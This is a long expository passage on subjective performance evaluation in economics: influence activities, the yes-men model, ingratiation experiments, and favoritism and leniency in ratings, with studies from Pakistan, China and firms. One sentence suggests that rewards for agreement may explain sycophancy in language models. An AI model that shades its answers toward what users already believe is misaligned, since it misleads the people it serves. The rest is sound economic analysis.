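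When teachers are ranked for fixed raises, noise makes pay risky and also weakens the incentive. If luck determines much of the ranking, an extra hour of preparation does less to move a teacher up, and the top raise doesn't grow to compensate. In the formula, noise reduces ‖g‖.

To measure noise, the researchers asked teachers whether their raise was out of their control, whether harder workers earned more, and whether the plan motivated them. By this measure, manager ratings were 0.14 standard deviations less noisy than test-based pay. Students' scores depend on much besides the teacher, whereas a manager can reward the work itself, so manager ratings can be less noisy even though a test is the more exact instrument.

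The effect of noisy ratings on results is harder to estimate, because schools with accurate managers may be better in other ways. Andrabi and Brown reasoned that a manager's accuracy should matter for incentives only where the manager sets the raises. To measure accuracy, they asked teachers how far off the manager's rating of three colleagues would be. They then calculated the difference in results between schools with accurate and inaccurate managers under the rating plan, and subtracted the same difference in schools where ratings did not affect pay.

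By this method, one standard deviation more noise lowered test scores by about 0.17 standard deviations. It also cut working time by 13 hours a week, which is hard to believe because that is a third of the working week and neither performance plan detectably changed how long teachers stayed at school each day. The method is fragile because manager accuracy only weakly predicts how noisy teachers find their pay. Teachers with inaccurate managers also found pay noisier in schools where the manager had no say over it, which suggests that those schools differed in other respects. The registered design called for managers to observe some randomly chosen teachers more often, which is a better source of variation, but the paper's estimate relies on teachers' opinions of their managers.

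On average, teachers thought their manager's ratings of colleagues were off by 0.8 of a step on the five-step scale. In the fifth of cases where teachers considered the ratings least accurate, they put the error at more than two steps, enough for an average teacher to be rated among the best. Manager-rated pay produced no detectable gain in test scores under those managers.

To test for distortion, the researchers used goals that managers had set for each teacher before anyone knew which plan the school would get. The goals covered administrative work, professional development, teaching methods and test results. As with accuracy, the researchers looked for effects that appeared only where ratings decided pay. Where managers put more emphasis on test results, scores rose but students did worse on the survey of attitudes and social development, though the decline on the survey is only marginally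 significant. An emphasis on professional development raised scores without that decline. So judgment can produce much the same distortion as a test-based formula if the person judging mainly wants higher test scores.

Andrabi and Brown combined the estimates and calculated that the lower noise of manager ratings should raise test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations compared with test-based pay, while the weaker focus on tests should lower them by about 0.03. The two effects nearly cancel, and together they account for almost all of the actual gap of 0.006. For the survey of attitudes and social development, noise and distortion together explain only about half of the gap.

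The close match on test scores is partly due to luck. Based on the paper's standard error, noise could have contributed anywhere from about zero to 0.05 standard deviations, a range far wider than the gap that noise helps to explain. The videos of lessons are better evidence that manager ratings reduce distortion, because they show directly what teachers did.

### A bank that went back to a formula

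The Pakistani trial replaced a formula with judgment, but the international retail bank Global Financial Services combined the two. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied the bank's bonus plan in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003). The plan used a balanced scorecard, which measures things such as customers and strategy as well as financial results. Supervisors decided how much each measure would count, as the pay committee did at the law firm Bennett, Strang and Farris. The bank later returned to a formula.

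According to Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting who summarizes the study, supervisors ignored some of the measures on the scorecard, brought in factors that were not on it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism in the bonuses, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

Supervisors also gave more weight to financial measures than to nonfinancial ones, although the point of a balanced scorecard is to look beyond financial measures. Among the nonfinancial measures, they gave no extra weight to those that best predicted financial results. They gave more weight to measures with a set target than to those without one. A target does not make a measure more informative, but supervisors may have relied on targets because they make it easy to see who did well.

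In the model of Baker and colleagues, the supervisor uses discretion to discount numbers that are easy to raise. The bank's supervisors do not seem to have done this. Their discretion therefore gave employees little protection from the distortion a formula causes, and it made evaluation less predictable than a formula would have.

The complaints do not prove that supervisors played favorites. An honest supervisor who reconsidered the criteria every few months would look much the same to an employee whose bonus had just shrunk. A single bank without a comparison group also cannot show whether employees gamed the measures less under the scorecard than they would have under a formula. The case does show that judgment can fail for reasons unrelated to gaming. It also suggests that the Pakistani schools may have avoided the same trouble because managers there had to state their criteria in advance.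 But the bank study covered several years, and the schools' single year of raises may have been too short for similar resentment to build up.

### Discretionary bonuses at car dealerships

Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, studied when employers add judgment to a formula, using data on 526 department managers at 250 car dealerships in the United States. The dealerships used discretionary bonuses more where departments depended heavily on one another and where long-term investment in intangibles mattered more. In both situations, a department's current figures leave out much of what its manager contributes.

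Discretionary bonuses were also more common when the dealership had made a loss, and when the formula set a target that was hard to reach and costly to miss. Gibbs and colleagues interpret these bonuses as insurance, which gives managers something even if they miss a target because the local economy slumped. Such bonuses may be well worth paying, but this insurance does nothing about gaming. The popularity of discretionary bonuses is therefore poor evidence that employers find them effective against gaming.

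The bonuses had larger effects on productivity, profit and satisfaction with pay among managers who had been at the dealership longer. The study attributes this to trust. A companion article, *The benefits of evaluating performance subjectively* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2005), also stresses trust between the manager and the evaluator. The finding fits only loosely with the idea of the discretionary bonus as an implicit contract, because such a contract depends on future dealings and tenure measures past ones. Long-serving managers may also respond better because those who responded poorly are no longer at the dealership.

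Judgment that lowers someone's pay may work differently from judgment that raises it. *Incentive Effects of Subjective Allocations of Rewards and Penalties* studies employees who could see whether managers had overridden a formula-based ranking. Performance improved after an override in the employee's favor and declined after one against the employee, beyond any effect of the reward or penalty itself. A supervisor who wants to correct gaming usually has to override the formula against the employee, by paying a salesman less than his figures would earn him. That may still be worthwhile if the prospect of a penalty discourages enough gaming beforehand. Otherwise, the employer loses effort by making the correction, much as the evaluators in Sebald and Walzl's experiment lost out by giving low ratings.

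### One size of raise

None of these studies can trace a value curve. The Pakistani schools used only one scale of raises for both performance plans, so with the flat-raise schools included, each curve has two points. Two points can't show whether a curve keeps rising or is about to turn down.

The stakes were also modest. The best and worst teachers' raises differed by 10 percent of salary, whereas profit goals at Heinz could determine up to 40 percent of an employee's pay. Managers who limited test preparation when 10 percent was at stake might not be able to do so at 40 percent, because teachers would have more reason to hide it or to try to win the manager's favor instead.

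In a ranking with fixed raises, a more accurate manager in effect provides a stronger incentive. Test scores were higher where managers were more accurate, which suggests that scores were still rising with the strength of the incentive. But the estimate of noise is uncertain, and test scores can keep rising after true performance has begun to fall.

The dealerships chose their own bonuses for reasons such as an operating loss, so comparing large bonuses with small ones would also compare different businesses. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2024) ran another experiment in Pakistan, with agricultural advisers in Punjab, but it varied the basis for bonuses and extended them to supervisors. To trace the curve, an experiment would have to test several sizes of raise under both a formula and a manager's rating, and measure the results by an outcome that did not affect anyone's pay.

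## Effort spent on influencing the evaluator

When a supervisor's opinion affects pay or promotion, employees have a reason to try to influence it. A clerk can earn a better assessment by doing her job well, but also by picking tasks her supervisor is likely to notice, pretending to agree with him, or collecting his children from school. An influence activity is effort aimed at improving an evaluator's assessment at the expense of work the organization values more.

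Two papers from 1988 set out the theory. Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) considers the decisions that managers make after a worker has signed her contract, such as who gets a promotion or the better shift. She has a stake in these decisions if she would lose by changing jobs and her contract doesn't compensate her for a bad decision, as contracts usually don't in that case. She will then spend valuable time trying to influence the manager.

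In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) argue that employees' attempts to influence decisions take attention and effort away from productive work and also make the decisions worse. Bad decisions can do a lot of harm even when the attempt takes little effort. For example, a ten-second compliment could help the wrong person get promoted.

### Influence, gaming and useful work

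Employees use influence activities to exploit distortions in a supervisor's opinion, much as they exploit distortions in a formula by gaming it, but which activities work depends on the supervisor. At Sears, an unnecessary repair earned the same commission whoever managed the shop. But a clerk who has learned that her supervisor likes long reports may have to work out a new supervisor's preferences from scratch.

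Trying to please a supervisor is not always an influence activity. If the supervisor wants what the organization wants, an employee who works to please him is doing what the employer hoped for.

Extra effort on a real task is harder to classify when an employee chose the task because her evaluator would see it. Suppose a clerk has a free afternoon. She can survey poor households for the supervisor who will rate her, or clear a backlog of benefit claims for another supervisor who will not. She chooses the survey. If the survey is worth more to the township than the claims, the incentive has worked. If it is worth less, she has engaged in an influence activity, even though the survey is useful. Her motive is the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing the value of the work she left undone.

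Whether self-promotion is wasteful depends on how much of it there is. If a supervisor would otherwise overlook a well-run project, an hour spent telling him about it makes his rating more accurate and may be worth the time. But if all ten clerks in an office spend an hour a week writing him such reports, the office loses ten hours a week and he may learn little about which of them is best.

### The case for limiting discretion

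Milgrom concludes that an efficient organization limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organization. Suppose two nurses want the day shift, and the clinic would gain $100 by giving it to the more suitable one. If the manager is free to choose, each nurse spends ten working hours, worth $30 an hour, making her case. The clinic then loses $600 of work to gain $100. It would do better to assign the shift by seniority, even though that rule sometimes picks the less suitable nurse. A good choice of head nurse, however, may be worth thousands of dollars to the clinic, enough to justify tolerating some lobbying.

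A discretionary bonus falls between these cases. Employees care a lot about who gets it, but it also encourages work that a formula misses. Baker and colleagues' main model includes this benefit of discretion but not the effort employees spend on influence, so it may overstate how much an employer should rely on judgment. Lincoln Electric's fixed average score and the Pakistani schools' preannounced criteria restrict discretion, but neither stops an employee from lobbying for a higher place in the ranking.

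Milgrom and Roberts describe three ways to discourage influence. An organization can limit who has access to decision makers and who takes part in decisions. It can change its criteria to favor people who do productive work well. It can also use financial incentives to reward productive work directly. They find that an efficiently designed organization uses financial incentives only as a last resort, after changing its criteria and its rules on participation.

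### An experiment with two supervisors

Efforts to influence an evaluator are hard to study because employees hide them, and because an employee may be friendly or work hard for other reasons. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems by randomly choosing whose opinion would count.

Their experiment covered 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. They were young college graduates on two-year contracts who worked in rural townships as clerks, primary-school teachers or nurses. Nearly all wanted a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 percent of such graduates in these provinces get one. Each graduate had two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and both gave her tasks. Normally only one supervisor evaluates her, and she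 knows from the start which one.

In September 2017, the researchers assigned two-thirds of the graduates to a "revealed" scheme, in which they randomly picked one of each graduate's two supervisors as her evaluator and told her his name. They assigned the rest to a "masked" scheme and told them only that a random draw at the end of the evaluation cycle would pick the evaluator. The provincial governments confirmed the arrangements in official letters. Under both schemes, the researchers did not tell the supervisors which of them would be the evaluator.

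In June 2018, both supervisors rated each graduate on a scale from 1 to 7. Up to five colleagues also rated her anonymously, but only the opinion of the supervisor who served as evaluator counted toward a permanent post. The provinces seem to have followed this rule. A graduate whose evaluator rated her one point higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to get a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating had no detectable additional association with the outcome.

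About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the sample during the year, mostly because they or their supervisors moved to other posts. Dropout rates were similar under the two schemes.

### How masking lowers the return on influence

Suppose a graduate has two supervisors, one of whom will evaluate her, and a few spare hours a week. Spending those hours on one supervisor's favorite project adds 1.5 points to his rating of her and nothing to the other's, while spending them on general work, such as helping villagers apply for benefits, adds 1 point to both ratings. If she knows which supervisor will evaluate her, she gets a higher rating by working on his favorite project.

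When the two supervisors are equally likely to evaluate her, targeted effort brings her 1.5 points half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.75. General work still brings 1 point for certain, so she switches to it. Dividing the targeted effort between the two supervisors doesn't help, because that also yields 0.75.

Masking fails if targeted effort is effective enough. If that effort added 2.5 points, its expected return under masking would be 1.25, and the employee would keep making it. Masking also fails if she can guess who the evaluator will be. With the original numbers, she gains by targeting one supervisor whenever she is more than two-thirds sure that he will evaluate her.

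In this example, masking raises the nonevaluating supervisor's rating from 0 to 1 and lowers the evaluator's from 1.5 to 1. In the model of de Janvry and colleagues, the graduate instead divides her time among several activities, and each gets harder the more she does of it. Masking still raises the nonevaluating supervisor's rating, but the evaluator's can rise or fall because he gets less targeted effort and more general work.

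The law firm Bennett, Strang and Farris used uncertainty similarly when it declined to tell partners how much each measure would count. De Janvry and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in which uncertainty about the payment rule reduces gaming of objective measures too.

### Effects on ratings and pay

Under the revealed scheme, the evaluator rated the graduate more highly than the other supervisor did. The published estimate of 0.31 points is the change in the gap between the two supervisors' ratings when the role of evaluator passed from one to the other. This change counts the evaluator's advantage twice, because one supervisor loses it and the other gains it, so the average advantage is about half of that, or 0.16 points. Under masking, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*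 (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022), a summary of an earlier draft, reports an evaluator's advantage of 0.22 points under the revealed scheme and 0.02 under masking.

The table shows the published effects of masking relative to the revealed scheme. An effect at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Effect of masking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.04 |
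| Nonevaluating supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total monthly pay (yuan) | +49 | 22 |
| Nurses' total monthly pay (yuan) | +116 | 62 |
| Chance of a permanent post (percentage points) | +1.4 | 2.4 |

Colleagues gave an average rating of 5.13 under the revealed scheme and 5.35 under masking. (The earlier summary has 5.12 and 5.34.) The difference is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues were generous, since on average 71 percent of them placed the graduate in the top 10 percent of the organization, but they had no obvious reason to be more generous under one scheme than the other.

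The rise of 49 yuan in monthly pay is 2.3 percent of total pay, or 2.4 percent in the earlier summary. Base pay is the same for all graduates in a county who started in the same year and do the same type of job, so the researchers attribute the difference to bonuses, such as those for overtime and night shifts. Nurses earn about 20 yuan for each extra night shift, so their gain of 116 yuan, estimated from only 193 nurses, would correspond to nearly six more shifts a month.

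Pay is the only measure of performance that is not simply someone's opinion, but the effect on pay is the least certain result. In their online appendix, de Janvry and colleagues calculate how far the loss of graduates from the sample could have skewed each estimate. The effect on colleagues' ratings ranges from 0.18 to 0.24 points. The effect on pay ranges from 5 to 53 yuan, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Some work units also set their own criteria for bonuses, so pay may partly reflect the opinions of people in charge.

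The graduates seem to have gained little from knowing who would evaluate them. Their evaluators rated them no higher than under masking, and they were no more likely to get a permanent post. The townships probably got less good work from them.

Every graduate in the experiment faced a subjective evaluation, and some influence probably continued under masking. The results therefore show how much performance improves when an employer hides the evaluator's identity, not how much influence reduces performance in total.

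### Real work and flattery

De Janvry and colleagues distinguish "productive" influence, which is extra effort on tasks the evaluator assigns or values, from "nonproductive" influence, which is flattery and personal favors. Their productive category is broader than the definition of influence activity used here, because it includes effort that does not displace anything more valuable.

They found better evidence of productive influence. When a supervisor was the known evaluator, graduates reported that he assigned about 3 percentage points more of their tasks. They were also 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they reported more improvement in the areas he considered important. None of these differences appeared under masking. The supervisors themselves did not report assigning more tasks, which suggests that the graduates changed what they prioritized.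 The evidence is modest, because the three differences taken together are only marginally significant.

The researchers could not observe flattery and favors directly, so they asked the graduates to name the hardest part of the job. About 15 percent chose handling the personal relationship with their supervisors, and the share was 3 points lower under masking. Graduates under masking were also slightly more likely to say that hard work pays off and that the civil service is meritocratic, although around 90 percent or more of all graduates thought so.

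Under the revealed scheme, evaluators rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher. This advantage disappeared under masking. If supervisors had simply preferred people from home, they should have rated them higher under both schemes, so the advantage seems to have depended on the graduate knowing which supervisor to win over.

The results do not fit the researchers' model neatly. The model treats an hour on one supervisor's tasks as equal in value to an hour of general work. If T is the graduate's total time and u is the time she spends on flattery and favors, her performance is

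P = T − u.

In the model, masking can therefore improve performance only by reducing flattery and favors, and the evidence on these is indirect. A shift from the evaluator's tasks to general work would leave performance in the model unchanged. If that shift explains the better ratings from colleagues, general work must have been worth more to the township than the work it replaced. This is plausible because a graduate who favors one supervisor's projects may neglect more urgent tasks for the other, but the experiment did not measure the value of the tasks.

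### Other explanations

The evaluators might have changed their behavior rather than the graduates, since a supervisor who discovered his role could have paid closer attention to the graduate or felt more invested in her career. But nearly two-thirds of supervisors in the revealed scheme did not know whether they were evaluators until they had finished their ratings. The estimated effect of being the evaluator was similar among supervisors who knew (0.35 points) and those who did not (0.33). Evaluators also knew the graduate's work no better than the other supervisors did, and heard about it no more often from her, her colleagues or the other supervisor.

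Masked graduates might also have tried to win over both supervisors instead of working better. That would explain why supervisors rated them higher, but not why colleagues, whose opinions did not count, did so too. It also fits poorly with the finding that fewer masked graduates named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job.

The graduates could also have tried to win over their colleagues, but they had little reason to, and most did not expect the researchers to ask colleagues for ratings. Colleagues from a graduate's hometown, who might be the easiest to influence, gave slightly higher ratings than others did, but masking did not detectably change the difference.

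Some graduates in the revealed scheme may also have given up because they had drawn an evaluator they considered hostile. Before the draw, the researchers had asked each graduate which supervisor she preferred. When they compared masked graduates only with those who had drawn their preferred evaluator, the effect on colleagues' ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.19 points, so discouragement can explain little of the effect.

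Resentment is harder to rule out. Colleagues may have given graduates in the revealed scheme lower ratings because they disliked seeing them cultivate a supervisor, even if their work was no worse. *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, shows that colleagues noticed something. The researchers asked them to guess which supervisor would give the graduate the higher rating. Under the revealed scheme, colleagues were about 6 percentage points more likely to name a given supervisor if he was the evaluator, although nobody had officially told them who that was. Under masking, there was no such difference. The higher pay under masking suggests that graduates actually worked better, but that estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive.

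### Where masking should work best

The theory implies that masking works better when the two supervisors value similar work. General work is attractive under masking because both supervisors value it. If one supervisor cares only about paperwork and the other only about visits to villages, no task counts fully with both, so a graduate has less reason to stop targeting one of them.

In the 2020 version, de Janvry and coauthors tested this prediction and three others, using colleagues' ratings as the measure of performance. The published version omits these tests. Masking appeared to work better when supervisors ranked the parts of the job similarly, but the estimated difference was barely larger than its standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

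The effect was also larger when the two supervisors assigned work about equally often, and this is the only one of the four results significant at the usual 5 percent level. Masking seemed to help less when one supervisor knew much more about the graduate's work than the other, but this result is significant only at 10 percent.

The same is true of the result for cautious graduates, defined as those who preferred a guaranteed 400 yuan to an even chance of 2,000. Masking raised colleagues' ratings by about 0.24 points for this group and 0.15 for the others. Cautious graduates have an extra reason to avoid targeted effort under masking, because all of it is wasted if they pick the wrong supervisor.

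The published paper adds that masking may not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the employer can identify him and commit to using him. Many employees have only one supervisor who knows their work well. To use masking, their employer would have to add a second evaluator who knows less, and accept noisier ratings in exchange for less effort spent on influencing the evaluator.

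## Telling the evaluator what they already believe

Supervisors often rely on employees for information as well as labor, and may have only their own opinions to judge that information against. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation can then give workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, and that this incentive arises from the firm's need to motivate them to work.

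### Paying for agreement

Suppose an analyst estimates what a small rival company is worth so that her boss can decide how much to bid for it. A good estimate takes work that he cannot observe, but he has a rough estimate of his own. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model's key condition, which is that nobody will ever learn more about the true value than these two estimates reveal. Under that condition, the boss has to reward the analyst for coming close to his own estimate.

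This works well as long as she knows nothing about his view. Both estimates scatter around the true value, so the more accurate hers is, the closer it tends to be to his. Her own estimate is therefore the report most likely to match his view.

Suppose her estimate of the company's value is $10 million, and a remark in a meeting suggests that his is about $16 million. Her estimate, his estimate, and the remark as a guide to his estimate each contain some error. Suppose these three errors are independent and have the same variance, set to 1, and that she knows nothing else about the company's value.

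Her own estimate suggests that the boss's view is 10. That prediction has a variance of 2, because it combines her error with his. The hint suggests 16, with a variance of 1. The best forecast weights each prediction by one over its variance, which gives weights of 1/2 and 1, or one-third and two-thirds of the total:

(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 16) = 14.

She therefore reports 14, though she believes the company is worth less. The boss has also looked at the company, so the hint contains some information about its value. As evidence of the true value, the hint has a variance of 2 and her own estimate a variance of 1, so her honest best guess is 12. Kim and Ryu similarly argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may sensibly follow instructions against her own evidence because they contain information. They add that people may also defy an instruction in order to appear able.

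The boss would rather she report the 10, because he already knows his own opinion and may count it twice if she mixes it into her report.

### Why the boss cannot recover the 10

If the boss knew that the hint was 16, he could calculate her estimate as 3 × 14 − 2 × 16 = 10. But he does not know what she gathered from his remark. A report of 14 could also come from an estimate of 12 and a hint of 15, or an estimate of 6 and a hint of 18.

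The best he can do is use his actual view in place of the hint. If that view is 15, he calculates 3 × 14 − 2 × 15 = 12. The hint was 1 too high, and the calculation doubles that error. Doubling an error quadruples its variance, so the number he extracts has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 around the true value, compared with 1 for her original estimate.

The boss could have cut the variance of his error from 1 to 0.5 by averaging an honest report with his own view. With the shaded report, he can only cut it to 0.83, so he loses two-thirds of the benefit of asking her.

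The hint also weakens her incentive to study the company. Suppose her pay falls with the squared gap between her report and the boss's view. Without a hint, halving the variance of her error would reduce the expected squared gap by 0.5. With the hint, the same improvement reduces it by only 0.07, while halving the variance of the hint's error reduces it by 0.27. She therefore gains about four times as much by learning more about her boss as by learning more about the company.

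### The price of honesty

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest. In the example, if the analyst doesn't mind shading, even a small reward for agreement makes 14 her best report. If she does mind, weaker incentives keep her report closer to 10. Suppose her discomfort grows with the square of the distance between her report and 10. If discomfort and pay matter equally to her, she reports 12. If pay matters three times as much as discomfort, she reports 13.

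This cost is separate from the cost of risky pay, since Prendergast finds that conformity causes inefficiency even when workers do not mind risk.

He also argues that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralized. The example suggests that this is partly because a shaded report is less useful to the boss. An honest report reduces the variance by 0.5 and a shaded one by only 0.17, so if consulting the analyst is as bad for the boss as an extra 0.3 of variance, he should consult her only if she will report honestly.

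Hiding the evaluator's identity, as in the Chinese experiment, would help somewhat. Suppose the analyst knows that two supervisors are equally likely to judge her report, and she has a hint about only one of them. Her best forecast is 14 for that one and 12 for the other, so she reports 13.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty, because an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can achieve both. In the example, the boss could ask the analyst for her own estimate and her guess at his. He would combine the two numbers with the weights above and pay her according to how close the result came to his view. She could then report 10 and 16 truthfully without losing any pay, since they combine to 14.

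However, this contract gives her no reason to tell the truth, because reporting 12 and 15 would pay just as well. She also has to admit that she has been guessing at the boss's opinion, and the boss has to know how accurate each piece of information is.

### Bosses who announce their opinions

A boss in Prendergast's model should hide his view for as long as possible, because an analyst who knew it exactly could repeat it without doing any work. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have bosses too, who may think poorly of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. The manager then gains by making sure his subordinates know what to say.

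Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that if a firm monitors its supervisors' decisions directly to prevent favoritism, the supervisors themselves can become yes-men.

Yes-men distort their reports because they are rewarded for agreement, and they can do so without flattering anyone or doing favors. The analyst may dislike her boss, and he may sincerely want the truth. If he understands her incentives, he is not deceived. He knows that her report leans toward his view, but he lacks the information to correct it. She doesn't have to spend time on an influence activity, since she may have heard the remark by accident. A similar reward for agreement may help explain sycophancy in language models, their tendency to agree with users.

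### An experiment on opinion conformity

In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) studied people who could change their stated opinions to please someone who decided their pay. Ingratiation means making oneself more attractive to another person for strategic reasons, for example by stating similar opinions.

In the experiment, 500 students in Lyon first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a proposed carbon tax and a proposal to give illegal immigrants legal status, each from 1 to 100. The researchers then put them in groups of three workers and one payer, regrouping them every round. The workers learned the payer's opinion on one topic and answered two quiz questions. The payer, whose own pay was fixed, could look at the workers' scores and opinions before giving one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each.

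In the main version, workers could privately change their stated opinion before the payer saw it. When they had initially disagreed with the payer, they moved closer 57 percent of the time and matched the payer's opinion exactly 11 percent of the time. In a comparison version, a random draw decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing could not improve a worker's chances of getting them. Workers still moved closer 32 percent of the time, perhaps because they liked to conform or were unsure of their own opinion. The 25-percentage-point difference is a rough measure of strategic conformity.

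When workers could not change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the payer's raised a worker's chance of getting the 10 points by 22 percentage points. When they could, it raised the chance by only 10 percentage points, so payers seem to have discounted agreement that might be insincere. Having the best quiz score raised the chance by 32 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second. About half of the 71 payers whom the researchers could classify gave detectable weight to having the closest opinion.

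The researchers also tried three changes to the main version. They charged workers 1 point for changing an opinion, tied the payer's earnings to the group's total quiz score, or gave all three workers the same four questions to make their scores more comparable.

| Version | Moved closer to the payer | Kept the same distance | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| More comparable scores | 62% | 32% | 6% |
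| Payer earns more if the group scores well | 59% | 32% | 8% |
| Workers pay to change opinion | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Random pay | 32% | 60% | 9% |
| Random pay, workers pay to change opinion | 4% | 95% | 1% |

Only the charge clearly reduced conformity, and its effect in the main version was not statistically significant in the first round, before players had influenced one another. In the original sessions, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of earning 5 extra points was worth about half a point on average. With a charge of 1 point, many workers could therefore expect to lose points by conforming, though nearly a third of them still did it.

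Tying the payer's earnings to quiz scores made payers reward the best performer more, but they still rewarded opinions similar to their own. Robin and colleagues conclude that incentive contracts can reduce ingratiation, though workers conformed about as often after the change as before. They contrast their conclusion with Prendergast's view that such contracts encourage dishonesty, but the two claims are compatible because the study's incentives applied to the payer, while Prendergast's apply to the worker.

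The experiment does not test Prendergast's mechanism. No decision depended on what the workers thought of reggae, and the payers could see the quiz scores, so they were not using agreement to detect hard work. The results suggest that many supervisors would reward agreement even if they had a better measure of performance, which is a separate problem from the one in the yes-men model.

### When favoritism makes agreement pay

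*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models the worker's conformity and the manager's response to it together. A manager tells a worker her opinion on an issue, the worker states his, and she then reports his performance to the firm. The closer his stated opinion is to hers, the more she tends to inflate the report. The firm has its own imperfect measure of his performance and cuts her pay when her report differs from it.

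Opinions run from 0 to 1. If the worker's real opinion is θ and the manager's is m, he states

(k × m + (1 + c) × θ) / (k + 1 + c),

where c is the cost of his work effort and k is the square of the manager's influence on his pay, divided by the firm's penalty for bias. His stated opinion therefore lies between his own and hers. If he thinks 0.2, she thinks 0.8, and k equals 1 + c, he says 0.5. A higher penalty brings him closer to 0.2. Without favoritism, he says 0.2, because pretending is costly and earns him nothing.

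In the model, ingratiation also lowers effort. The worker chooses effort as if his incentive were divided by 1 plus the squared distance between his real and stated opinions. In the example, that distance is 0.3, which cuts the incentive by about 8 percent. This result depends on the assumption that pretending makes each unit of effort more burdensome. If the burden of pretending were simply added to the burden of effort, ingratiation would not affect effort.

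Ingratiation raises the worker's expected wage when the penalty for bias is small and lowers it when the penalty is large. It always lowers the manager's wage. The firm usually loses too, though it can gain if its pay plan is so steep that each extra dollar of performance costs it more than a dollar in wages.

The manager can partly correct for ingratiation, because she told the worker her opinion and knows that he leaned toward it. If she hears 0.5 when her own opinion is 0.1, she infers that his real opinion is above 0.5 and inflates his report less. This benefits the firm and raises her wage. But Rusinowska and Vergopoulos assume that the worker does not expect the correction, and a worker who did expect it might lean further.

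The penalty that discourages favoritism in this model also leads the manager to report what she thinks the firm has observed rather than what she saw, even when she has no favorites. If she expected a performance of 10 but saw 14, and talent varies as much as her errors of observation, she reports 12.

### When later outcomes reveal the truth

In the yes-men model, nobody ever learns the truth, but in many jobs somebody does. If the firm buys the rival company, its profits will eventually show whether 10 or 16 was closer. If the analyst's pay depends on how close her report comes to that later value instead of to the boss's opinion, her best report is 12.

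The boss's opinion still affects the report, but he can remove most of that influence. If his own view were 15, he would calculate (3 × 12 − 15)/2 = 10.5, close to her original estimate. The variance of his final error would be 0.56, compared with 0.5 after a fully independent report and 0.83 after one shaded for agreement. Her incentives also reverse, and she gains four times as much from learning about the company as from learning about the boss.

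The later outcome does not have to be precise. Luck that affects the company's profits adds noise to the analyst's pay, but it gives her no reason to shift her report toward the boss's opinion. If her pay depended equally on the outcome and on his opinion, she would report 13.

The objection therefore succeeds if the firm learns the outcome while it can still reward the analyst, and if it learns the outcome whatever the boss decides. A forecast of next week's hospital admissions meets both conditions, because the patients come whether or not the manager believes the forecast. The takeover estimate may fail the second condition. If the analyst persuades her boss that the company is worth only 10, he may bid too little to win it, and the firm may never find out whether she was right. An employee who warns against a project has the same problem if the warning leads the boss to cancel it.

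Who interprets the outcome also matters. If the purchase goes badly, a boss who favored it can blame the economy or the managers who ran the company afterward. The analyst's pay then depends on the boss's opinion again. An objective measure of the outcome would avoid this, but a firm that had one would have less need for the boss's judgment.

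## Favoritism, leniency and compressed ratings

A supervisor can misjudge people even if none of them tries to influence her. She may show favoritism, rewarding some people out of personal preference, regardless of their performance. She may be lenient and rate everyone too generously. Or she may compress her ratings, so that they differ less than the performances do.

### Five employees and three errors

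Suppose five employees, including Ben and Dev, deserve scores between 40 and 80, with an average of 60. One supervisor likes Ben and dislikes Dev, and scores them accordingly. Another gives everyone 15 extra points. A third halves each score's distance from the average.

| Employee | True performance | Rating with favoritism | Rating with leniency | Rating with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
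| Ana | 40 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| Cara | 60 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Dev | 70 | 50 | 85 | 65 |
| Eva | 80 | 80 | 95 | 70 |

An employer who knew about the leniency could subtract 15 points from each rating, and one who knew about the compression could double each rating's distance from 60. Favoritism is harder to undo. The ratings in that column have the same average and spread as the true scores, so an employer couldn't tell from them that Ben and Dev have changed places.

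Leniency can also destroy information. If the scale stopped at 85, Dev and Eva would get the same rating. If each employee had a different supervisor, some more generous than others, subtracting the average generosity would still leave some employees in the wrong order.

Leniency and compression make judgment a weaker remedy for gaming. A lenient supervisor may let a salesman keep credit for sales he got by misleading customers. If she compresses her ratings, his honest colleague will be rated little better than he is.

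### Prendergast and Topel's model

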